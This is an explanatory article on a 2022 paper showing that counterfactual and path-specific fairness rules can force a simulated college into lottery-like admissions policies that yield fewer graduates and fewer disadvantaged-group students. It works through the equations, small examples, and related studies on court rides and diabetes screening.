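# Hamed Nilforoshan's worked examples of causal fairness harming protected groups

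## What does the admissions example assume, and which fairness rules does it test?

A college that follows one of the popular "causal" fairness rules can end up with fewer graduates, and fewer students from a disadvantaged racial group, than it would under another admissions policy with the same number of places. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated pool of applicants in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). They then proved that much the same happens under most of the rules they studied, in almost every population that meets some mild conditions.

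Hamed Nilforoshan and Johann Gaebler share first authorship of the paper, which they wrote with Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel. It won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) later included the argument in a longer survey, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

Causal fairness rules grew out of older rules that used only observed statistics. Some of those older rules required an algorithm to make errors at the same rate in every group, and others barred race as an input. In the slides for their conference talk, Nilforoshan and colleagues object to both kinds. If a college ignores race but looks at test scores, race may still affect its decisions indirectly, because race affects schooling and schooling affects scores. Error rates are hard to interpret when the decision itself changes the outcome,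 as it does if getting into a college makes a person more likely to graduate. Causal rules are meant to fix both problems by considering what would have happened if the decision, or the applicant's race, had been different.

### Potential outcomes and the causal graph

Statisticians describe "what would have happened" with potential outcomes, and every applicant in the example has two. Y(1) is 1 if the applicant would earn a degree after the college admits her, and 0 if she would not. Y(0) is the corresponding value if the college rejects her, and it can also be 1 because a rejected applicant may graduate from another university. If D is the decision (1 for admission, 0 for rejection), the outcome that actually occurs is Y = Y(D), and nobody observes the other one. The notation also assumes that one applicant's outcome does not depend on who else gets in. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge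 that a diverse class might itself help students graduate, but they leave this effect out for simplicity.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. Behind each variable stands an equation that computes it from the variables pointing at it plus some noise; *Counterfactual Fairness*, the 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues that introduced one of the rules below, defines a causal model in this way, as background variables, observable variables and a set of functions. The admissions graph has six variables:

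- Race, A, affects educational opportunity, E.
- Educational opportunity affects both academic preparation, M, and the score on an admissions test, T.
- Preparation also affects the test score.
- The decision, D, depends on race and test score, the only two things the college can see.
- Graduation, Y, depends on preparation and on the decision.

The arrows missing from the causal diagram are also assumptions. The model assumes that race affects graduation only through preparation and admission, so it leaves out family money that helps a student finish her degree regardless of her preparation. It also assumes that every admitted applicant attends.

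### The equations, and one applicant

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants. On average, one third belong to the disadvantaged group, a1 (hereafter the target group), and the rest to a0. The college can admit at most half of the applicants, so the budget b is 1/2. In the equations below, each U is an independent noise term, drawn from a standard normal distribution for E, M and T and from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 for Y. The symbol 1(a1) equals 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everyone else.

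- E = 1 − 1(a1) + U_E
- M = E + U_M
- T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E·M + 7·U_T
- Y = 1 if U_Y ≤ logistic(−1/2 + M + D/2), and 0 otherwise

The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. An admissions policy is a function d(x) that gives the probability of admitting an applicant with race and score x. A further uniform random draw then determines whether that applicant is admitted.

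Membership of the target group thus lowers E by one unit, and the other differences between the groups follow from that. Average preparation is 1 in group a0 and 0 in the target group. Average scores are 60 and 51, with a standard deviation of about 12 or 13 points within each group. If the college admitted everyone, 67.5% of group a0 and 50% of the target group would earn degrees. If it rejected everyone, 59% and 41% would. For any individual, admission adds 1/2 inside the logistic function, which multiplies the odds of graduating by about 1.65.

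An applicant from the target group might draw U_E = 0.5, U_M = 0.3 and U_T = 0.2. Her educational opportunity is then 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, her preparation is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and her score is 50 + 2 + 3.2 + 0.4 + 1.4 = 57. Her chance of a degree is logistic(0.8), or 69%, if the college admits her and logistic(0.3), or 57%, if it rejects her. If U_Y = 0.62, which lies between these probabilities, she graduates only if admitted, so Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The college sees only her group and her score, so it must treat her like every other member of the target group who scored 57, including those with far weaker preparation who had better luck on the test.

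### Rules on disparities in outcomes

Nilforoshan and colleagues sort the causal rules into two families. The family that limits disparities in outcomes uses race only to group applicants, and requires the college to treat people with the same potential outcomes alike across groups. In the formulas, "⊥" means "is statistically independent of", and the condition after the bar specifies the applicants among whom the independence must hold.

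**Counterfactual equalized odds** (D ⊥ A | Y(1)) requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group among those who would not. The two shares may differ, so the college can still favor likely graduates.

**Principal fairness:** D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1). Here the comparison runs between applicants who share both potential outcomes. (A more general version also conditions on some chosen covariates, W.) There could be four such classes, but the simulation has only three. The same draw U_Y settles both potential outcomes and admission only ever raises the chance of a degree, so nobody graduates because the college turned them down. The equations give these shares:

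| Class of applicant | Group a0 | Target group a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree whether admitted or rejected | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Degree only if admitted | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| No degree either way | 32.5% | 50.0% |

The applicant with a score of 57 is in the small class of applicants who would graduate only if admitted. Principal fairness compares her only with the 8.5% of group a0 in the same class, whereas counterfactual equalized odds compares her with everyone who would graduate if admitted, most of whom would also graduate if rejected. Principal fairness divides applicants more finely, but satisfying it does not guarantee counterfactual equalized odds, because the проportions differ between groups. Of those who would graduate if admitted, 87% in group a0 would also graduate if rejected, compared with 82% in the target group. If a college admitted these two kinds of applicant at different rates,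 but kept each rate equal across groups, it would satisfy principal fairness for both kinds and still slightly violate counterfactual equalized odds.

**Counterfactual predictive parity** (Y(1) ⊥ A | D = 0) requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in each group. It is the least demanding of the five rules because it constrains only the composition of the rejected pool. But a college with very few places may be unable to satisfy it. Such a college rejects nearly everyone, so the shares in its rejected pools stay close to those in the two groups as a whole, 67.5% and 50%, whomever it admits.

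### Rules on the effect of race on decisions

The other family asks what the college would have decided if the applicant's race had been different.

**Counterfactual fairness** requires that E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X], where X is the applicant's race and test score, D(a′) is the decision if the applicant's race were changed to a′, and E[·] denotes an average, not educational opportunity. Among applicants with the same race and test score, the share the college admits must equal the share it would admit if their race, and everything race affects, were changed.

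The condition concerns averages because applicants with the same score need not have the same counterfactual score. In the talk slides, three majority applicants all score 95. Had they belonged to the minority and had fewer educational opportunities, they would have scored 80, 85 and 90. If these three were the only applicants in their class, the college's probability of admitting a majority applicant with 95 would have to equal the average of its probabilities of admitting minority applicants with 80, 85 and 90.

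**Path-specific fairness** requires that E[D(Π, A, a′) | W] = E[D | W]. Changing race only along a chosen set of causal routes from race to the decision, Π, must leave the average decision unchanged among applicants with the same W. W is the information about the applicant that the comparison holds fixed. The admissions example uses race and score, so W = X. When Π contains every route and W = X, the rule becomes counterfactual fairness.

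The restriction has an ethical purpose. A college might accept race affecting its decisions through preparation, which matters for finishing a degree, and might want to use race directly in an affirmative action policy. But it might object to the path A → E → T → D, where schooling changes the test score without changing preparation. That path could represent access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. Nilforoshan and colleagues use only this path in the example.

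One finds a counterfactual score along the path by computing the model twice with the same noise. A table in Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows the noise terms repeated in both columns. The calculation for the applicant above is as follows.

1. Compute everything with her actual race. This gives E = 0.5, M = 0.8 and T = 57.
2. Change her race to a0 and recompute educational opportunity, keeping U_E = 0.5. It rises to 1.5.
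3. Leave her preparation at 0.8. The arrow from E to M is not on the chosen route, so M still receives the old value of E.
4. Recompute her score from the new E and the old M: 50 + 6 + 3.2 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 61.8.
5. Apply the admissions policy to a score of 61.8 and her actual race, a1, because the direct arrow from race to the decision is not on the route either.

| | Actual values | Race changed on all routes | Race changed on A → E → T → D only |
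|---|---|---|---|
| Educational opportunity, E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Preparation, M | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Test score, T | 57.0 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| Race the college sees | a1 | a0 | a1 |

Her gain along the single route is 4 + M, or 4.8 points, because the score equation includes an E·M term. The gain therefore varies with preparation, so two applicants from the target group who both scored 57 will generally have different counterfactual scores. Path-specific fairness requires the average probability of admission over the counterfactual scores of all such applicants to equal the probability of admission at 57.

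Each of the five rules permits more than one policy. A lottery that admitted every applicant with probability 1/2 would satisfy all of them except counterfactual predictive parity, because the rejected pools would again be at 67.5% and 50%. For each rule, Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore choose the permitted policy with the highest utility, defined as expected degrees plus a bonus for each student admitted from the target group.

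### What it means to change someone's race

In the simulation, one changes race by flipping 1(a1) and recomputing. It is harder to say whether this operation corresponds to anything outside the simulation. In their slides, the authors call counterfactuals of race "epistemologically problematic", and in the paper they cite the statisticians' maxim "no causation without manipulation". A researcher who treats race as a cause has to specify what changing a person's race from white to Black would involve.

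Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, take the objection further. Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants were admitted but only 35% of female applicants were. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analyst draws one path directly from sex to admission and another through choice of department, then computes the effect of each separately. This works only if the graph is modular, meaning that one can intervene on any one mechanism without changing the others.

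Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex or race fits a modular causal graph. Such a graph assumes that sex or race first exists in the individual as a bare trait, then produces social consequences, and would keep its meaning however those consequences changed. They argue that many of these supposed effects partly make up the category. Applied to the admissions graph, their argument is that unequal schooling is part of what belonging to a racial group means in a given society, so there is no separate "race" to place at the start of the arrow from A to E. They propose replacing causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show what features give a group its social meaning. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarizes the point by saying that people have to settle what a social category is before they can discuss its causal effect.

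Nilforoshan and colleagues have a partial answer. Researchers can sometimes manipulate *perceived* race in practice, for instance by putting a different name on a job application or by hiding an applicant's appearance from the person deciding. This seems to help with only one arrow of the graph, the direct one from race to the decision. A new name on the form doesn't change the applicant's schooling, preparation or score, and both counterfactual fairness and the path-specific rule in the example depend on how the score would have changed.

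The difficulty of defining a change in someone's race mostly affects the rules about the effect of race. Counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and counterfactual predictive parity require only the counterfactual in which the college makes a different decision, which it could do, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still ask what the groups are. The difficulty also does little to weaken the argument of Nilforoshan and colleagues, who assume that the change is well defined and examine who would be admitted. If the change has no clear meaning, counterfactual fairness has a problem regardless of its effect on the number of graduates.

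## Which admissions policies does a utility-based approach choose?

To compare fairness rules by their results, one needs a way to rank the classes a college might admit. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a utility, a number for how much a decision maker values admitting an applicant with a given race and test score:

u(x) = E[Y(1) | x] + λ · 1(a1)

The first term is the applicant's chance of earning a degree if admitted. The second is a bonus, λ ≥ 0, for members of the target group. A decision maker with λ = 1/4 is indifferent between a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating and a majority applicant with a 75% chance.

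Members of an admissions committee may well disagree about λ, so Nilforoshan and colleagues look for policies that every member would reject, whatever their λ. Policy A Pareto dominates policy B if A fits the budget, no decision maker prefers B, and at least one strictly prefers A. If every decision maker strictly prefers A, then B is strongly Pareto dominated. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies within the budget that no other policy Pareto dominates. Because λ can be zero or arbitrarily large, strong dominance here requires strictly more graduates and at least as many target-group students.

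### Why every efficient policy uses group cutoffs

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, every policy on the frontier is a group threshold policy, which admits everyone above a cutoff that may differ by group. Suppose a college rejects one target-group applicant with a 70% chance of graduating and admits another with a 50% chance. Swapping them adds 0.2 expected graduates without changing how many applicants are admitted from each group. The bonus λ applies to both applicants, so it cancels, and every decision maker gains the same 0.2. Every policy except a group threshold policy allows such a swap and is therefore strongly dominated.

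The formal proof does this with probabilities. If a policy is not a threshold policy within some group, there is a utility level t* with some admitted applicants below it and some rejected ones above it. Call these two shares of the population m_lo and m_up. The proof lowers the admission probability of every applicant below t* by the fraction m_up, and admits a fraction m_lo of the rejected applicants above it. The first change frees seats for a share m_lo · m_up of the population and the second fills them, so the class stays the same size and its utility rises.

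The proposition also covers other formulas, provided that decision makers agree on whether admitting a given applicant has any value and rank applicants *within* each group in the same order. They may disagree to any extent about how applicants from different groups compare.

### A small example

The following numbers are made up for this explanation. A college has 150 seats and 300 applicants:

- 200 majority applicants, of whom 120 have high scores and 80 have low scores;
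- 100 target-group applicants, of whom 40 have high scores and 60 have low scores.

In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would graduate if admitted.

Suppose the college admits 100 high scorers and 10 low scorers from the majority, and the 40 high scorers from the target group. It can expect 80 + 4 + 32 = 116 graduates. Another 20 majority high scorers have not been admitted. If the college replaces the 10 low scorers with 10 of them, it can expect 120 graduates. The number of target-group students does not change, and everyone on the committee is better off because the college can expect four more graduates.

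Now let m be the number of target-group students, between 40 and 100. The best the college can do is admit all 40 high scorers from the target group, m − 40 of its low scorers, and 150 − m majority high scorers. Expected graduates are

0.8 × 40 + 0.4 × (m − 40) + 0.8 × (150 − m) = 136 − 0.4m.

| Target-group students, m | Majority students | Expected graduates | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
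| 40 | 110 | 120 | Anyone with λ below 0.4 |
| 55 | 95 | 114 | Only someone with λ exactly 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 96 | Anyone with λ above 0.4 |

Each extra target-group student admitted reduces the number of graduates by 0.4, because a low scorer takes the place of a high scorer. None of the three policies dominates another, so members of an admissions committee could disagree about which to choose without any of them being mistaken.

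Not every group threshold policy is efficient, though. The college could fill its seats with all 120 majority high scorers and 30 of the 40 target-group high scorers. It would again expect 120 graduates, but it would admit ten fewer target-group students than at m = 40. A decision maker with λ = 0 would be indifferent between the two policies, and all others would prefer m = 40, so this policy is dominated but not strongly dominated.

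### The cutoffs in the simulation

With only two score levels, the frontier is a straight line and most decision makers end up at one of its corners. Scores in the simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues vary continuously, so the frontier curves and each λ picks its own point on it. A normal approximation to their published equations gives roughly these policies:

| Policy | Cutoff, group a0 | Cutoff, target group | Share of a0 admitted | Share of target group admitted |
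|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (most graduates) | 55 | 58 | 62% | 27% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 56 | 56 | 60% | 31% |
| λ = 1/4 | 60 | 49 | 47% | 55% |

A college that cares only about graduates would require a *higher* score from the target group. Average preparation is lower in that group, so a given score is more likely to reflect luck on the test. The target-group applicant from the previous section, who scored 57, is close to the cutoff at λ = 0 and well above it at λ = 1/4, the value Nilforoshan and colleagues use when they compare fairness rules.

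The single cutoff is also on the frontier. A decision maker with a λ of about 0.05 would choose it, though the college may have adopted it for a different reason.

### Choosing by consequences

Nilforoshan and colleagues favor what they call a consequentialist approach, in which the college writes its preference for diversity into the utility and then picks the best feasible policy, without first ruling any out by a fairness condition. They would still use causal reasoning to predict the effects of decisions. They concede that, in practice, it is hard to estimate those effects and to find out what people actually prefer. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, call similar problems uncertainty and subjectivity, and add a third, aggregation.

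Estimation is hard in admissions because a college learns Y(1) only for the students it admits. If it has never admitted anyone with a score of 45, it can't tell from its own records how such students would do, and after changing its policy it must wait years to see who graduates.

Sharad Goel, one of the four authors, had already worked on both difficulties with another team. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) studies free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. The team used 22,283 cases from 2017 to 2019 to estimate who would miss court without a ride. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who got one would appear. If the office spends an $80,000 budget to get the most appearances per dollar, it spends an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38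 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

Their utility therefore counts good outcomes and subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between spending on each group and average spending. Given estimates of the effects, a standard linear program finds the best policy, typically in one or two seconds for a problem with 1,000 types of client.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues polled 136 Americans about an imaginary county with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the court. Most respondents would accept fewer court appearances in return for more rides to court for Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both wanted, on average, to give Black clients about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. This is decent evidence that people care about the distribution as well as the total,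 but it doesn't settle whose preference the county should adopt, and somebody must set the size of the penalty before the optimization can start. The researchers also acknowledge that officials may not want to state such trade-offs openly. They suggest showing people pairs of realistic scenarios and inferring the trade-off from their choices.

They propose experiments to estimate the effects. The simplest is a randomized trial, and the sample size their analysis guarantees is sufficient is the same with or without the penalty in the utility, because the penalty depends on who gets the money, which can be calculated without knowing anyone's outcome. They also tested adaptive methods, which shift assistance toward what seems to work as results arrive. In 2,000 simulated runs with 1,000 clients each, the two best adaptive methods lost much less utility during the experiment than a randomized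 trial and ended with better policies. With a mild penalty, one of them spent $2.21 less on the average Vietnamese client than the $5 overall average, compared with $3.36 less without the penalty.

A public defender could run such an experiment. It is harder to imagine a college admitting weak applicants at random to see who graduates, and the college would have to wait years for the results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest replacing slow outcomes with early signs, such as a client's confirmation that she will attend court. A college might be able to use first-year grades this way, if they predict graduation well enough.

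In their paper, they also caution readers about fairness rules. In a synthetic population with two equal groups, they required the county to miss the same share of each group's clients for whom a ride would make the difference. The resulting policy was on the frontier, and they objected only that it was at a different point from the one their hypothetical policymaker preferred, which is a much milder fault than being dominated.

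### Diabetes screening

The utility-based approach looks most convincing when resources aren't scarce. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider screening for diabetes when there are enough tests for everyone. Testing imposes a burden, including discomfort and lost time, but a patient who has diabetes benefits from early treatment. If r is a patient's risk of having diabetes, she should take the test when r times the benefit of treatment exceeds the burden of the test. When the benefit is 50 times the burden, the cutoff is 1/50, or 2%. Because testing one patient doesn't deprive anyone else of a test, the policy that is best for the population is also best for each patient.

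Their analysis of survey data on about 15,000 American adults uses a cutoff of 1.5%, following an earlier medical study. At that cutoff, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Doctors could screen 75% of both groups by raising the Asian cutoff to 2.2% and lowering the white one to 1%, but then some Asian patients would miss a test they need and some white patients would get one that isn't worth having, with no offsetting benefit to either group.

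Ignoring race has a similar effect. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk and overestimates that of white patients. A nominal cutoff of 1.5% then works like a cutoff of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of survey data and gives the example of a hypothetical 40-year-old white patient. The race-blind model estimates this patient's risk at 1.9%, but only 1.3% of such patients have the disease, so the model recommends a test that will, on average, do the patient more harm than good.

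A 1.5% cutoff implies that the benefit of treatment equals the burden of about 67 tests. At a risk of 1.3%, the expected benefit of screening equals the burden of 0.87 of a test, so a patient screened needlessly has a net loss of 0.13 of a test. An Asian patient just below the nominal cutoff, with a true risk near 3%, forgoes a benefit worth about two tests and avoids the burden of one. These losses are real but small, because the patients whose decisions change are mostly near the cutoff, where testing makes little difference to their welfare. Corbett-Davies and colleagues remark that the loss from ignoring race can be smaller than one might expect. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) varied the value of detecting a case in a sensitivity analysis, and the benefit of including race changed relatively little.

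Corbett-Davies and colleagues worry that race-specific risk scores could also encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races. A consequentialist should count this effect, but a formula that adds up benefits patient by patient omits it.

The diabetes case also doesn't carry over fully to admissions. When a doctor wrongly leaves out a patient, that patient loses something and nobody gains. When a college changes its policy, some applicants lose places to others, even if the new class has more graduates and more target-group students. Pareto dominance in the admissions example is based on decision makers' preferences, so a policy that dominates another can still leave some applicants worse off.

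### People who value the procedure

The phrase "every decision maker" covers only those whose preferences fit the utility. Someone might believe that a college should never treat two applicants with the same score differently because of race, even if fewer students graduate as a result. Someone else might want race to have no influence on the decision, even through schooling. No value of λ represents either view, because both concern how the college decides and the utility depends only on whom it admits. People with these views don't support a fairness rule as a way to get more graduates, so showing that it yields fewer does not refute them, though they may not have known that their principle has this effect.

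A preference for equal treatment of groups is easier to accommodate. The spending penalty in *Learning to Be Fair* depends on group totals. If everyone's place costs the same, replacing one admitted member of a group with another doesn't change those totals, so the argument for group cutoffs still holds under this penalty.

### Graduates, or graduations caused by admission?

The utility in the admissions example counts every degree the college's students earn, including degrees they would have earned elsewhere. In the model, admission raises the chance of a degree by about 12 percentage points, from 44% to 56%, for an applicant with preparation M = 0.25, but by only 6 points, from 82% to 88%, for one with M = 2. The second applicant still has far higher utility, because utility depends on the chance of a degree after admission, not on how much admission raises it.

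A decision maker who wanted admissions to produce as many additional degrees as possible would use E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] instead. Under the same approximation as before, admission most increases the chance of a degree for applicants who score in the low fifties, and this decision maker would turn away the very best scorers, who will mostly graduate anyway. The two kinds of decision maker rank applicants within a group differently, so Proposition 1 does not cover a committee that includes both. A college may reasonably care about its own graduates, but if the aim is to help people get degrees, the published utility measures the wrong thing. The court example in *Learning to Be Fair* is then the better model, because rides go to people whose behavior a ride would change.

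Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, reuse the admissions simulation and base a fairness measure on how each group would fare if the college admitted nobody. The target group's degree rate would then be about 70% of group a0's. A policy is "no worse off" if it leaves the groups at least as equal as they are in that baseline. They find that a range of efficient policies fully meets this standard, while only one efficient policy gives equal admission rates and none gives equal graduation rates among admitted students.

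So a college can satisfy a fairness measure and stay on the frontier. This measure makes that possible because it requires little. It treats the world without the college as a fair starting point, although that world already contains the unequal schooling that produced the gap, and it does not determine which efficient policy the college should choose. Enouen and colleagues concede that the result depends on the population studied and on what counts as worse off, and that the measure does not guarantee anything to any individual.

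### The law on race in admissions

Most policies on the frontier would be unlawful in the United States. In 2018 Corbett-Davies and colleagues could still describe certain race-conscious admissions programs as legal in the first version of their survey, citing a 2016 Supreme Court decision. Even then a fixed bonus like λ was legally doubtful, because the Court had struck down the University of Michigan's automatic points for minority applicants in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Court held that the race-conscious programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colleges may not set different cutoffs for different racial groups, though they may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

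The ban also rules out the λ = 0 policy, because it sets a higher cutoff for the target group. In the simulation, the lawful choice on the frontier is a single cutoff of about 56, which admits 31% of the target group and 60% of the majority. A committee that wants more diversity needs other information. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention geography and socioeconomic status, which policymakers may be freer to use, but the admissions model includes neither.

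## Why do counterfactual and path-specific fairness lead to a lottery?

In the admissions simulation, the best policy under either counterfactual or path-specific fairness is a lottery that admits every applicant with probability 1/2, whatever their race or test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best policy in each case with a linear program, using λ = 1/4, and then proved that a lottery is often the only policy a college can use under rules of this kind.

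A lottery for 50,000 places gives about 16,667 of them to the target group. If admitted, 67.5% of group a0 and 50% of the target group would graduate, so the college can expect about 31,000 graduates. The graduate numbers for the other policies below use the same normal approximation as the cutoffs in the previous section.

| Policy | Target-group students | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,667 | 31,000 |
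| λ = 0 (most graduates) | 9,000 | 39,000 |
| One cutoff for everyone | 10,000 | 39,000 |
| Top half of each group | 16,667 | 38,000 |
| λ = 1/4 | 18,000 | 38,000 |

The lottery admits far more target-group students than the policy that maximizes graduation alone. Nilforoshan and colleagues claim that some other feasible policy produces more graduates and admits more target-group students than the lottery, and the λ = 1/4 policy does both. The single cutoff, the lawful choice in the United States, yields about 8,000 more graduates than the lottery but admits over 6,000 fewer target-group students.

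### The lottery in the 300-applicant example

The college with 150 seats and 300 applicants shows where the lottery comes from. Counterfactual fairness requires an assumption about how applicants would have scored as members of the other group. Suppose the shares are these (they are made up, like the rest of the example):

| Actual group and score | Would score high in the other group | Would score low |
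|---|---|---|
| Majority, high | 60% | 40% |
| Majority, low | 10% | 90% |
| Target group, high | 90% | 10% |
| Target group, low | 40% | 60% |

The shares are consistent with the applicant pool. Of the 200 majority applicants, 72 + 8 = 80 (40%) would score high if they were members of the target group, the same percentage as actually score high in that group.

Let H0 and L0 be the admission chances of majority applicants with high and low scores, and H1 and L1 the chances in the target group. Counterfactual fairness then gives four equations:

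- H0 = 0.6·H1 + 0.4·L1
- L0 = 0.1·H1 + 0.9·L1
- H1 = 0.9·H0 + 0.1·L0
- L1 = 0.4·H0 + 0.6·L0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives H0 − L0 = 0.5·(H1 − L1), and subtracting the fourth from the third gives H1 − L1 = 0.5·(H0 − L0). The gap between high and low scorers in each group must be half the gap in the other, so both gaps are zero. The first equation then reduces to H0 = H1, so all 300 applicants have the same chance of admission. With 150 seats, the college can do no better than set that chance at 1/2.

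It then expects to admit 50 target-group students and to have 92 graduates, 64 from the majority and 28 from the target group. A policy on the frontier admits 55 target-group students and has 114 graduates.

The same thing happens with a continuous score. Each applicant's chance of admission must equal an average of chances in the other group, and averaging unequal numbers narrows their spread. In the simulation both groups draw the same noise, so neither group's chances can be more spread out than the other's, and the two spreads must be equal. That is possible only if every applicant has the same chance in both worlds. A target-group score of 57 could correspond to many majority scores, and each of those to many target-group scores, so all applicants must have the same chance.

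### Theorem 2 and the version with age

The paper's Theorem 2 generalizes the example. Let X, the information the college has about an applicant, take finitely many values, and let Z be a part of X that stays the same when race changes along the chosen routes. Suppose that if race were changed, a positive share of the applicants with any given X would move to each value of X in the other group that has the same Z. Then any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, or path-specific fairness with W = X, can depend only on Z.

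The proof starts with an applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Under the fairness rule, her chance is an average of chances in the other group, none of which is higher. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so everyone in the other group has that same chance. Each remaining applicant's chance is an average of these equal chances, so it is the same too. The argument works as long as every share in the average is positive, however small. An appendix extends the proof to continuous information under additional technical conditions.

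In the admissions model, the test score is the only information besides race, and race affects it. That leaves nothing for Z, so only lotteries qualify. Adding more information that race affects doesn't help. In their slides, Nilforoshan and colleagues add interviews and extracurricular activities to the test score, and the college still has to ignore all three.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also consider adding age, which they assume has no causal connection to race. Admissions decisions could then depend on age but on nothing else. A college could admit all its older applicants and none of its younger ones, but it could not prefer the higher-scoring of two applicants of the same age. They accept that someone might want such a policy in some settings, but think it is largely an unintended result of the mathematics.

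Theorem 2 does not cover path-specific rules that hold less information fixed than the college has (W ≠ X). These rules still typically lead to dominated policies, but for a different reason, explained in the next section.

### If race changed every score by the same amount

Theorem 2 excludes the case where changing race adds the same constant c to every applicant's score. In that case, a policy whose cutoffs differ by c between races gives every applicant the same decision in both worlds, so it is fair by the rule.

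The published equations come close to this case. Nilforoshan and colleagues do not work it out, but it follows from deleting one term, E·M, from the equation for the test score:

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + 7·U_T

Changing any applicant's race from a1 to a0 raises E by 1 and therefore M by 1, so the score rises by 4 + 4 = 8 points. Average scores are 58 in group a0 and 50 in a1, the target group. With cutoffs of 58 and 50, the college admits half of each group, which uses its whole budget. A target-group applicant who scores 51 would score 59 as a member of a0 and get in either way, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

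This policy is also on the frontier. At the cutoffs, the chance of a degree is about 70% in group a0 and 50% in the target group, so a decision maker with a λ of about 0.2 would choose exactly this policy. In this version of the model, that decision maker would therefore lose nothing by requiring counterfactual fairness. The policy produces about 38,000 graduates, compared with 31,000 under the lottery, and admits the same number of target-group students.

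Nilforoshan and colleagues reply that such uniform shifts "would seem to be the exception rather than the rule", since race probably affects test scores in complicated ways that differ from person to person. That is plausible, but the size of the differences also matters, and Theorem 2 applies even when they are tiny.

In the full model, race changes few admission decisions. Moving from a1 to a0 raises an applicant's score by 9 + E + M points, which averages 9 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, while scores within the target group have a standard deviation of about 11.5. Suppose the college admits the top half of each group, with cutoffs of about 59 and 50. By a normal approximation, only about 3% of applicants would get a different decision if their race changed. These applicants are all near the cutoff, where the violation is severe, since about half of those who only just get in would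 have been rejected in the other group. Still, complying exactly would mean about 7,000 fewer graduates, and a college that cared about the principle might reasonably tolerate the 3%.

### The race that the committee sees

The paper seems to use two versions of the path-specific counterfactual. In its worked table, the committee still sees the applicant's actual race, as it did for the applicant whose score rose from 57 to 61.8. The proof of Theorem 2 seems to change the race the committee sees as well, because it compares the applicant with members of group a0. The linear program that finds the best policies does the same. The two versions agree under counterfactual fairness, since race changes along every path.

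If race stays fixed at the decision, the path-specific rule compares applicants only with others in their own group, so the two groups can have different admission rates. The college could admit 80% of the target group and 35% of the majority through separate lotteries and still comply.

A decision maker with λ = 1/4 would value a randomly chosen target-group student at 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 and a randomly chosen majority student at 0.675, so among such pairs of lotteries she would admit the whole target group and a random quarter of the majority. The college would then have 33,333 target-group students and about 28,000 graduates. This policy is still strongly dominated, because admitting the top-scoring quarter of the majority instead of a random quarter would produce more graduates without displacing anyone from the target group. But it differs greatly from the even lottery that Nilforoshan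 and colleagues report.

The exemption for constant shifts also depends on which group the committee sees the applicant as belonging to in the altered world. Without the E·M term, the single route adds 4 points to a target-group applicant's score. If the committee sees her as a member of a0, cutoffs that differ by 4 points satisfy the rule. If it still sees her as a member of the target group, no cutoff within the range of scores satisfies it. For example, with a cutoff of 50, an applicant who scored 48 would move to 52 and get in.

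### Silva's defense of counterfactual fairness

Ricardo Silva of University College London introduced counterfactual fairness with three co-authors. Silva (2024) answers several critics of the rule in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He does not mention the admissions paper, but some of his points are relevant to it.

He argues that counterfactual fairness restricts predictions, and that decisions come later. A college might predict applicants' first-year grades with a counterfactually fair model, then allocate places based on those predictions and other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. A coin flip satisfies the rule, but one can look for the most accurate predictor that the rule allows. In his view, anyone who expects the rule alone to produce Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it".

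*Counterfactual Fairness* only partly supports this reading. Its formal definition concerns a predictor, but its abstract calls a *decision* fair if it is the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and in a loan example the predictor is the actual decision to lend. Silva concedes that the abstract used the two words interchangeably. Nilforoshan and colleagues note the same ambiguity in the literature and choose to study decisions, which is reasonable given that wording.

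Separating the two steps would not help the college in the simulation much anyway. It knows only race and test score, so its prediction can depend only on those two, and the argument behind Theorem 2 applies to predictions as well as admission chances. The only exactly fair prediction is therefore a 62% chance of a degree for everyone. The college could then set a minimum intake for the target group, but it would have to choose at random within each group.

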